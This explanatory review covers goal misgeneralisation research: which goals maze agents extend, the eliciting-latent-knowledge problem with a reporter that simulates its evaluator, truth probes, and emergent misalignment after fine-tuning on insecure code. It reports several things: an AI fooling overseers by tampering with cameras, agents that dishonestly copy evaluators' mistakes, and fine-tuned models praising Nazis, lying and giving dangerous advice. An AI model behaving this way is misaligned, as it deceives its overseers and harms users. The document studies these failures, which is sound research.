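The same arithmetic explains why an early goal can hinder a later one. The table adds a third feature, diamond, which is as salient as cross.

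| Training | If shapes are more salient: red / cross / diamond | If red is more salient: red / cross / diamond |
|---|---|---|
| red cross only | 1 / 4 / 0 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 1.8 / 3.2 / 4 | 4.8 / 0.2 / 1 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 / 4 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 1 / 0.2 |

In the second row of the right-hand column, red already has value 4 when training on the red cross begins. The agent is only 1 short of the target, and red gains most of that, so crosses gain almost no value.

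### How much the order matters

In the actual fit, the target value was about 1.43, and *S* included effects of one feature on another. Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters, 55 of them in *S*, to all 298 agents at once. They compared the model's error with that of simpler models, using a measure that is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
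|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column is the harder test, because there the model predicts the effects of a kind of training it was not fitted to. Its predictions were far better than assuming that both objects were equally likely. Across all agents, excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, it identified the preferred object in 79% of pairs that were not near ties.

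The third row is good evidence that early goals persist, since leaving them out increased the error by about a third. The evidence that order matters is weaker. A model that ignored order did almost as well on all agents, and identified the preferred object only half a percentage point less often. This is not very surprising, because in half of the two-stage agents without distractors, the two goals had no feature in common. If features don't affect one another, training on a blue diamond after a red cross doesn't change the values of red and cross, so the order makes no difference. Brown and Young saw strong effects of order only when the goals shared a feature, and they concede that their model may not fully capture these effects.

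All the agents had the same convolutional network design and were trained with the same algorithm in the same kind of maze, in at most two stages. Brown and Young mention work suggesting that much longer training might reduce the influence of salient features and early goals.

### Colour in one maze, shape in another

An earlier test had the opposite result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggested that it was choosing by colour.

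Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the program in this test shrank each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent saw it. In a sample of large mazes, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When they remained visible, they were one to four pixels in size, too small to show much shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object had a square of 16 × 16 pixels. The difference in size probably explains much of the difference in results, but the networks were different too, and neither group tested the effect of object size alone.

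Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the training mazes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

They attribute this to how computers store colour. An image consists of separate red, green and blue grids of numbers, and a yellow pixel has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem regardless of any preference for shape. Agents on black backgrounds split roughly evenly between preferring red and green lines, and this preference accounted for about half the variation in their choices between the gem and the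 red line (*R*² = 0.56).

The explanation is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may also have learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black. They expected no goal misgeneralisation, because the agents could detect the line in only one grid. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly, and the experimenters could not explain why.

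Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so these results matter for their predictions. They argue that training many agents in similar ways serves much the same purpose as repeating each agent's training. That is reasonable for estimating the average effect of red or of crosses, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent would have had the same preferences with another seed. Part of the model's remaining error may come from chance differences between seeds.

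### What the prediction is relative to

The training history predicts the goal only together with *S*. If ***w*** starts at zero, training on a goal *φ* gives another object *φ*′ the value

*V*(*φ*′) = (1/τ) *φ*′ · *SS*ᵀ*φ* / ‖*S*ᵀ*φ*‖².

The matrix *SS*ᵀ therefore measures how similar objects are for the agent. Its diagonal gives the strength of each feature. The fitted values are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is weaker than cross but stronger than diamond, which is consistent with the different preferences of the agents trained on a red cross and a red diamond.

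Brown and Young attribute this measure of similarity, *SS*ᵀ, to the network's architecture. But it also depends on how the network was trained and on what kind of images, since the black walls and the size of the objects on the screen presumably affect it.

*S* might depend on the language used to describe the objects, as simplicity did for "green" and "grue". To check, suppose that an observer drops the word "red" and describes each object by whether it is a cross and by its "total", which is how many of the two features, red and cross, it has. A red cross has a total of 2, while a red ring and a blue cross each have a total of 1. The table gives the values after training on a red cross with a target of 5.

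| Basis for the prediction | Vocabulary | Red ring | Blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that both basic features are equally salient | red, cross | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Assume that both basic features are equally salient | cross, total | 2 | 3 |
| Use salience measured from behaviour | red, cross | 1 | 4 |
| Use salience measured from behaviour | cross, total | 1 | 4 |

If an observer assumes equal salience, the prediction depends on the vocabulary. Measuring salience avoids this, because changing the vocabulary then changes the entries in *S* but not the predictions. The measured fact depends on how the agent represents objects, not on the observer's words.

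That representation is a matter of convention in the sense that the engineers could have chosen differently. If they had used another network, or stored the images as hue and brightness instead of red, green and blue, the agents might have extended their goals differently. Once the engineers have built and trained an agent, though, its similarity measure doesn't depend on the observer, just as its number of parameters doesn't.

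The observer still makes some choices. Brown and Young chose to vary colour and shape, and assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Replacing "red" with "total" keeps sums as sums, but Miller's trick of defining a word as "both or neither" would not. The assumption about sums appears to be only approximately right. The error was 0.125 when Brown and Young fitted a separate value for every feature in every agent, and 0.092 when they fitted a separate value for every object instead. Some of the agents' preferences therefore depended on combinations of features, or on something that "colour" and "shape" do not describe.

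### Simple in which encoding?

A more familiar proposal is that networks learn the simplest goal that fits their training. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, conjectured that an agent will tend to adopt the goal that takes the fewest parameters to encode, because more settings of the network produce that goal. The post reported no experiment, and one reader replied that the order in which things are learned may matter more. The conjecture is hard to apply to the maze agents because "go to red things" and "go to crosses" are about equally simple in English. To predict which goal an agent would adopt, one would need to know how many parameters this network needs to encode each.

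Experimental evidence suggests that some networks favour simple functions. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues repeatedly gave a fully connected network random parameters and recorded which function from binary inputs to yes or no it computed. The probability of a function *f* was roughly proportional to 2^(−*K̃*(*f*)), where *K̃* is a measure of complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens files by exploiting repetition, so a function ten bits more complex was about a thousand times rarer. Other ways of sampling the parameters and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

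Sterkenburg objects to treating this as a preference for simplicity as such. Any assignment of probabilities to functions corresponds to some encoding in which the more probable ones are shorter, so every learner is biased towards simple functions in some encoding. The experiment is still informative because Mingard and colleagues used an existing compression method, and the network's biases could have failed to match it. They found that this kind of network is biased towards functions that compress well by that method, which is a more specific claim than that it is biased towards simple ones.

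Theoretical work links networks to several other encodings. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that choosing the network with the smallest weights strongly favours functions that short programs can compute. It also cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates the size of a network's weights to the size of a binary circuit. Another result it cites relates the complexity of two-layer networks to the length of a formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of "and" clauses joined by "or".

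A function's complexity can differ greatly between these encodings. For example, a circuit can compute whether an odd number of ten inputs are on with nine gates that each compare two signals, but a formula in disjunctive normal form needs 512 clauses. The function is simple for one kind of network and extremely complex for another, so predicting what a network will learn requires knowing which encoding applies to it. Results about the smallest possible weights predict what training produces only if training comes close to finding those weights.

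Even a correct account of what networks prefer would not explain why those preferences lead to right answers. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, note that the classical theorems of learning theory link the simplicity of a whole class of models to good performance on new cases. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem links that kind of simplicity to success on new cases. The classical theorems would not have covered the maze agents either, since the test mazes were outside the training distribution.

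## An honest reporter or a simulator of its evaluator: a proof that correct feedback is not enough

Anyone could see which object a maze agent went to. It is harder to tell what a question-answering agent is aiming at, because people often want answers they can't check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such an agent to report what it knows, even where its trainers would believe a false answer.

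### A diamond that may only look safe

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good to them. But footage can look good because the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. A predictor that predicts such footage correctly must somehow represent the tampering.

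Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to use simple cases where people can tell what happened, but two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. A direct translator expresses in human terms what the predictor has worked out. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that nobody could notice, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

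Friedl and colleagues use a simpler example, an agent that learns from an engineer's labels whether code snippets are correct. The table assumes that the agent itself can detect every bug.

| Snippet | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Agent that simulates the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | "correct" | "correct" | "correct" |
| has an obvious bug | "incorrect" | "incorrect" | "incorrect" |
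| has a bug that the engineer misses | "correct" | "incorrect" | "correct" |

If the training set contains only working code and obvious bugs, every label is right and both agents earn full marks.

### Diagrams of who can see what

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to state the problem. These are like Pearl's causal graphs but distinguish three kinds of variable: decisions, chance variables, which describe the environment, and utilities, which describe the reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides.

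In the code example, whether the snippet works is a chance variable, *Y*. The agent's answer is a decision, *D*, and the engineer's verdict is another chance variable, *E*. The reward, *U*, depends on *D* and *E*. There is no arrow from *Y* to *U*, because the engineer can reward an answer only for matching the verdict.

A variable is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846, although others had already inferred its position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. An AI system can know more than its developers about a latent variable even if both receive the same data. For example, the operator of a drone may receive every reading from its laser scanner but be unable to tell an object's shape from the numbers.

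### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Formally, the answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible value *y*′,

*P*_A(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ *P*_A(*Y* = *y*′ | observations),

where *P*_A stands for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the environment.

Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but untrue. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but makes an equally honest and untrue call by overruling a correct report in the belief that someone has bribed them. The first referee lacked information, while the second had it but lacked an accurate model of the linesmen.

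Theorem 4.1 covers agents that lack neither. Suppose the agent's observations determine the value of *Y*. Then, in suitable environments, an agent above some level of capability always has true best guesses, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's result that the errors in an agent's model shrink in proportion to its regret. An accurate model would give the true answer a probability of 1. If the agent's probabilities are off by at most 0.3, it gives the true answer at least 0.7 and every other answer at most 0.3, so its best guess is true.

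Rewarding true answers therefore seems to be a good way to get honest ones. It works even for agents with poor models, since an agent that wants to be right does best by giving its best guess. But developers can reward true answers only where they know the truth. Theorem 4.1 also requires the agent to adapt well to a very wide range of changes, and good marks on easy snippets are weak evidence that it does.

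### Two goals with the same best policies

A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between two utility functions if the same policies are optimal for both in every training distribution. The functions diverge substantially if, in some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for one does very badly on the other. CoinRun's training levels had this ambiguity between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

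Lemma 1 assumes that training may produce any agent whose policies are optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that diverges substantially from it, the resulting agent may misgeneralise. The proof uses an agent that pursues the other goal perfectly everywhere. Its policies in training are also optimal for the intended goal, so training may produce it. But it performs very badly on the intended goal in the distribution where the two goals diverge.

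The lemma is simple, and its conclusion is close to its premise. It is useful because it shows that developers who want a guarantee would have to deny either the ambiguity or the assumption that training may produce any of the optimal agents.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the engineer misses 80% of bugs of a certain kind. When the agent sees such a bug, the answer "correct" matches the engineer's label 80% of the time, so an agent that is optimal in training will answer "correct" even though it knows about the bug.

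Random labeling mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer accidentally mislabels 5% of all snippets, the true answer still matches the label 95% of the time.

Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues had made the same point informally, noting that a human simulator copies people's mistakes and so fits their labels better than an honest reporter does.

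The result has less force in practice because it applies only to a perfectly optimal agent. If one training snippet in 1,000 contains the kind of bug that the engineer usually misses, an honest agent loses only 0.0006 of a point per snippet on average. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum could easily leave the agent honest. The proof also covers only the agent's answers in training. An agent could copy the engineer's verdicts on snippets like those in training and report its own best guess on all others. Friedl and colleagues would still call it a simulator, since it has a policy of matching the evaluator, but it would be far more useful than an agent that always matched the evaluator.

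To answer dishonestly, an agent must also have a belief that differs from its answer. An agent might learn that the engineer approves of short, tidy snippets without ever working out whether they run, and it would then have no belief about the bug to report. Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that the agent has such a belief, but the theorem applies only if the agent's reward depends on the world in a suitable way. The diamond example avoids this problem because the predictor has to keep track of tampering to predict the footage.

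### When the evaluator makes none

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The policies that best match the truth in training are then the same ones that best match the evaluator, but on harder cases they differ. By Lemma 1, training that doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, though with correct labels this is no longer certain.

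The word "may" is much weaker than "every". The same training may also produce an honest agent, and the theorem gives no probability for either outcome.

Developers can try to make the labels correct in more cases. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, plan the tampering and label the footage. The labels would be correct even where an onlooker would be fooled, so a reporter that simulated an ordinary onlooker would do badly. But a reporter that simulated a more careful person, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would pass in training and fail when a plan used physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more of the physics, but Theorem 5.2 still applies if the improved evaluator would make mistakes somewhere.

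### Whether training is indifferent

An obvious reply is that real training is never indifferent, as Brown and Young's maze agents illustrate. A training method could likewise be biased towards honest agents.

The reply is correct, so the theorem gives no reason to expect simulators more than honest agents. But Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. An unknown bias therefore doesn't provide a guarantee. Someone would have to show that the bias exists, favours honesty over simulation, and continues to do so as systems become more capable.

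Christiano and colleagues tried to design such biases by penalising some feature of the simulator. For each penalty, they tried to imagine a predictor that would make it fail.

- **Complexity.** A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. But the size of the human model is fixed. If the predictor's model is large and very unlike ours, the translation rules may be longer.
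- **Computing time.** A translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a simulator must reason its way from the footage to a human conclusion. This fails if that reasoning is easy enough on the training questions. Christiano and colleagues found this objection less discouraging than their earlier ones, since a clever choice of questions might make simulation too slow.
- **Use of late results.** A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, but a simulator seems to need the final footage. However, suppose that the thief first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond. It is then settled what people will believe before it is settled whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would often answer sooner than an honest one.
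- **Inconsistency.** People could compare the reporter's answers about two nearly identical scenes, one with visible tampering and one without. A dishonest reporter would then have to keep its stories consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it could, but call their argument far from watertight.

These counterexamples are imagined, so they are poor evidence about what training usually produces. But they show that none of the penalties is known to work for every predictor, the standard Christiano and colleagues had set. At the time, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting that standard exists.

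### Honesty without shared variables

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers model the world with the same variables, and that each question is about one of those variables. Otherwise "the value of *Y* that the agent considers most probable" may not refer to anything. They ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable missing from its model.

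Translating between ontologies is sometimes fairly easy. For example, a predictor may have no variable for the diamond's location, but have a variable for what is at each point in space. An honest reporter can search those points for a diamond and then choose between "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". Other translations may be far harder to find.

Christiano and colleagues suggest looking at explanations. Suppose a system describes the world only as physical fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. People would say the chair looks the same because it is the same chair. If nothing has happened to the chair, the system should say "yes". If someone has swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, that explanation is false, and a plain "yes" would be wrong, even though the system has no concept of a chair.

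A harder case involves people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the believers ask a system that knows about viruses whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues think it should say yes, because what the believers call miasma is something real that causes this pattern of illness, but no if a poisoner had caused it. Many people would find it odd to call the yes honest, since the system's own model contains no bad air. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy here and would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure.

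This account makes honesty depend on which explanations people rely on and how wrong a rough explanation can be before it counts as false. The system's beliefs don't set that standard, so someone has to. In the code example, the developers may fail to learn whether an agent is honest, but in the miasma example there may be no fact to learn until someone decides what the question means.

### Looking inside the model

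The theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour. The developers' data consist of the situations, the agent's policies, what the developers can observe and the rewards. The theorem therefore does not cover methods that also use the agent's internal state, and Friedl and colleagues suggest such methods as a direction for practical work.

The usual method is a probe, a simple program like the one that Barman and colleagues used to read the last digit of a sum from a model's internal state. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, the numbers that the layer's units pass on. To train a probe for truth, researchers run the network on many statements that they have labelled true or false, and adjust the probe's weights until its sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.

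Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes can find the truth when a model's answers are false. On each of 12 tasks, they fine-tuned eight language models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 37 + 15 = 62 true. Bob is like an evaluator whose mistakes a model can learn, and these models generally did learn to copy them.

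The experimenters trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.79 on average. A probe that tracked Bob's answers would have scored about 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%.

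This is good evidence that the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and that a probe trained on easy questions could find the right answer on hard ones. But the share of the difference that the best method recovered ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on questions about sentiment or which hemisphere a city is in, excluding two tasks in which Bob's mistakes were hard to learn. The models had also learned a great deal before being taught Bob's mistakes, and a model that learned a subject only from Bob might have no separate representation of the truth.

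Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that learns what the probe scores look like across all layers on Alice's easy questions, and raises an alarm when they look different. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method does not need to find the truth, so its alarm could warn people not to trust an answer, but would not tell them the right one.

### What a label teaches a probe

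A probe trained on labels is subject to the same ambiguity that the theorem describes. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's own output agree, so a probe that fits her labels may have learned either. Mallen and colleagues point this out. In their tests, probes in the middle layers usually continued to track the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. If people supply the labels, a probe may also have learned to predict what a person would say.

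Recent work has found rivals to truth that are much simpler than a simulated person. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. We would expect this from a probe that had learned whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth in plain statements but is its opposite in negated ones. Probes in the middle layers did well on both kinds.

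Poulis and colleagues then made the questions harder without requiring new facts. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well to statements that required a few steps of counting or arithmetic. Training probes on the counting statements could recover a direction for truth, but only in later layers. So it may be a mistake to look for both easy and hard truths in a single layer.

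Other results are more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on factual statements also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries when the prompt supplied the relevant information. When a model gave 20 answers to the same trivia question, the probes could also filter out false ones.

Training without labels is one way to avoid copying a human labeller. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, finds a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get confident and opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so do other things, such as an engineer's opinions. If she would say that a program works, she would also deny that it doesn't. Determining which end of the direction is "true" also requires some labels or another source of information.

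In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this method and several others, including probes trained with correct labels on easy comparisons of numbers. One test used public statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. They asked about accuracy, but most methods separated the statements by political leaning, which was more salient to the model. In another test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and performance fell even though the character was right only half the time. No method did reliably well across the tests. Combining easy labelled questions with unlabelled hard ones, or combining several probes, helped only partly.

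These experiments used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Canavan and colleagues did not let their models reason step by step before answering. Larger models may represent truth more prominently. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered more of the truth from more capable models, although all the models they tested were small by current standards. A more capable model may also represent what its evaluators would say better, and none of these experiments tested whether a probe would detect the truth rather than the evaluators' answers.

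Developers could test whether a probe is simulating their engineers by planting bugs that they know the engineers miss. A probe that flagged those bugs would not be simulating these engineers, but it might still be simulating better ones. The developers could rule that out only with bugs that the better engineers would also miss.

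## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data: which trait they extend

Fine-tuning a language model on buggy code can change its behaviour in ways that nobody was looking for. The training examples may all show one narrow behaviour, such as putting security holes into programs. The model could learn just that behaviour or a broad trait that implies it, such as harming users whenever it can, since both fit every example.

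### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant always answered coding requests with insecure code. No user asked for insecure code, and the assistant never mentioned the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the experimenters then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" About 20% of its answers were misaligned (roughly, in conflict with human values). The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The rate rose to 65% when they reworded the questions to evoke coding. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

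Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset led to misaligned answers on the ordinary questions. The second control shows that the code alone didn't determine what the model learned. They suggested that malice isn't needed to explain why an assistant would give a teacher flawed code on request. A player of the number game would reason similarly. Unrequested security holes are much more probable from a malicious assistant than from a helpful one, while requested ones are about as probable from either.

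Data other than insecure code can also have this effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports, collecting eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for models trained on medical advice, 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such rates shift substantially when different judges score the same answers.

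### Old names for birds

The trait need not be harmful. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes answered as if it were the 19th century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

The bird names fit several concepts. The model could have learned to use old names for birds, to use old names for all animals, to write like an old work of natural history, or to answer as someone living in the 19th century would. Most people would call the answer about the telegraph wrong, but the training examples don't mention inventions, so people must be judging the answer by something other than those examples.

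### Repairs that work only in some contexts

A developer might try to remove an unwanted trait by adding good examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing the insecure code with helpful answers to ordinary chat questions. They then asked the usual questions both plainly and with an instruction to put the answer into a code template.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, code template |
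|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With the template, the models gave misaligned answers even to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. Someone who tested only the plain questions would miss it and conclude that even a small share of good examples solves the problem. The models had learned something like the broad trait, restricted to prompts that look like code, rather than only to write insecure code.

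The condition can also be a topic. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When a user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Adding good examples afterwards worked better. After GPT-4o had learned from the insecure code and then from 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers with the template were misaligned, though this was still about ten times the rate for plain questions.

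When Dubiński and colleagues framed the usual questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, even though it had been fine-tuned on the control dataset, in which the requests are legitimate. GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same dataset did so only 0.3% of the time, so the explanation in terms of malice may be right for GPT-4o but incomplete for GPT-4.1.

Another repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. When they gave the same instruction in the test, 21.6% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, although none of them was about trivia. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the wrong training answers itself. In a similar experiment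 with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on another model's reasoning as well as its answers cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

The prompts that bring the trait back can be hard to predict. In one experiment, models were trained under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and some of them also returned to that character when instructed never to do so. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It finds that behaviour learned under one instruction spreads further when the model's persona under that instruction is close to its default persona. When a model first learned to respond to web text in the same way with and without the instruction, behaviour from later fine-tuning under the instruction spread more widely.

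### Why the broad trait wins

A network can learn the narrow behaviour alone. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models to do this by penalising changes to their answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the models learned the general trait. The general solution achieved a lower loss on the training data than the narrow one, withstood random disturbances better, and had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text. Dubiński and colleagues cite this work as showing that the two solutions correspond to different directions in the model's activations.

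Training may have produced the general solution because it is simpler, but a better measure of simplicity than the length of an English description is how much training has to change this particular network to produce each behaviour. "Gives harmful advice" is shorter than "gives harmful medical advice", but "uses old names for birds" is about as short as "answers as if it were the 19th century". The case of "grue" also suggests that English is not the relevant language for measuring simplicity.

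A simplified calculation, with the same arithmetic as for the maze agents, shows how this can favour the broad trait. Suppose that one adjustment, *a*, adds 2*a* to the score of harmful answers on every prompt, and another, *b*, adds *b* on prompts that look like code. Training on insecure code has to raise the score by 5 on those prompts:

2*a* + *b* = 5.

The smallest change that does this, measured by √(*a*² + *b*²), is *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

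| Solution | Size of the change | Rise on code prompts | Rise on all other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fits the insecure code (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) | 2.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Change confined to code prompts (*a* = 0, *b* = 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Most of the change therefore spreads to other subjects, although training did not require it. If the training data also include ordinary conversations in which harmful answers must not become more likely, *a* must be 0, and only the second row fits. The model then looks harmless in conversation but not on prompts that look like code, as in the experiments with mixed data. Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar division into an unconditional and a conditional part, but without this arithmetic.

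In the example, fine-tuning produces the broad trait only because *a* has twice as much effect as *b*. In a real model, pretraining would have to produce this difference. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains how this can happen in very simple networks, where the scale of the weights before pretraining affects which features fine-tuning later reuses. There is also evidence that a small change to a language model is enough to produce the broad trait. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers have done so with a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest set of extra parameters they can attach to a model and train.

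### Characters learned from human text

A popular explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes a bad character more active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified several "misaligned persona" features that changed during such fine-tuning, including one for a toxic persona. Strengthening these features made models more misaligned, and weakening them had the opposite effect. The toxic persona feature sometimes changed before the models' answers showed any misalignment.

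In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on four models with public parameters. When they strengthened a single feature in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

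When researchers find a feature in a misaligned model, the fine-tuning may have created it rather than used one that was already there. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by identifying a set of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning. It also compares their effects with those of random directions, and offers the result as a reason the broad solution is so easy to reach.

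The outcome also doesn't seem to depend on one particular training schedule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the schedule to look for a model that fitted one narrow dataset equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This is evidence only about where ordinary training leads, because Soligo and colleagues did find a narrow solution when they penalised changes on other subjects.

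### Whether there is one concept of "evil"

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the evil-persona explanation. They argue that the misbehaviour spreads from the training data to whatever the model represents as similar. To test this, they averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far its activations on each of 822 other prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

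This is good evidence that researchers can predict where the misbehaviour will appear before they fine-tune the model. But −0.73 overstates how well the method predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues first averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the network layer that gave the best result.

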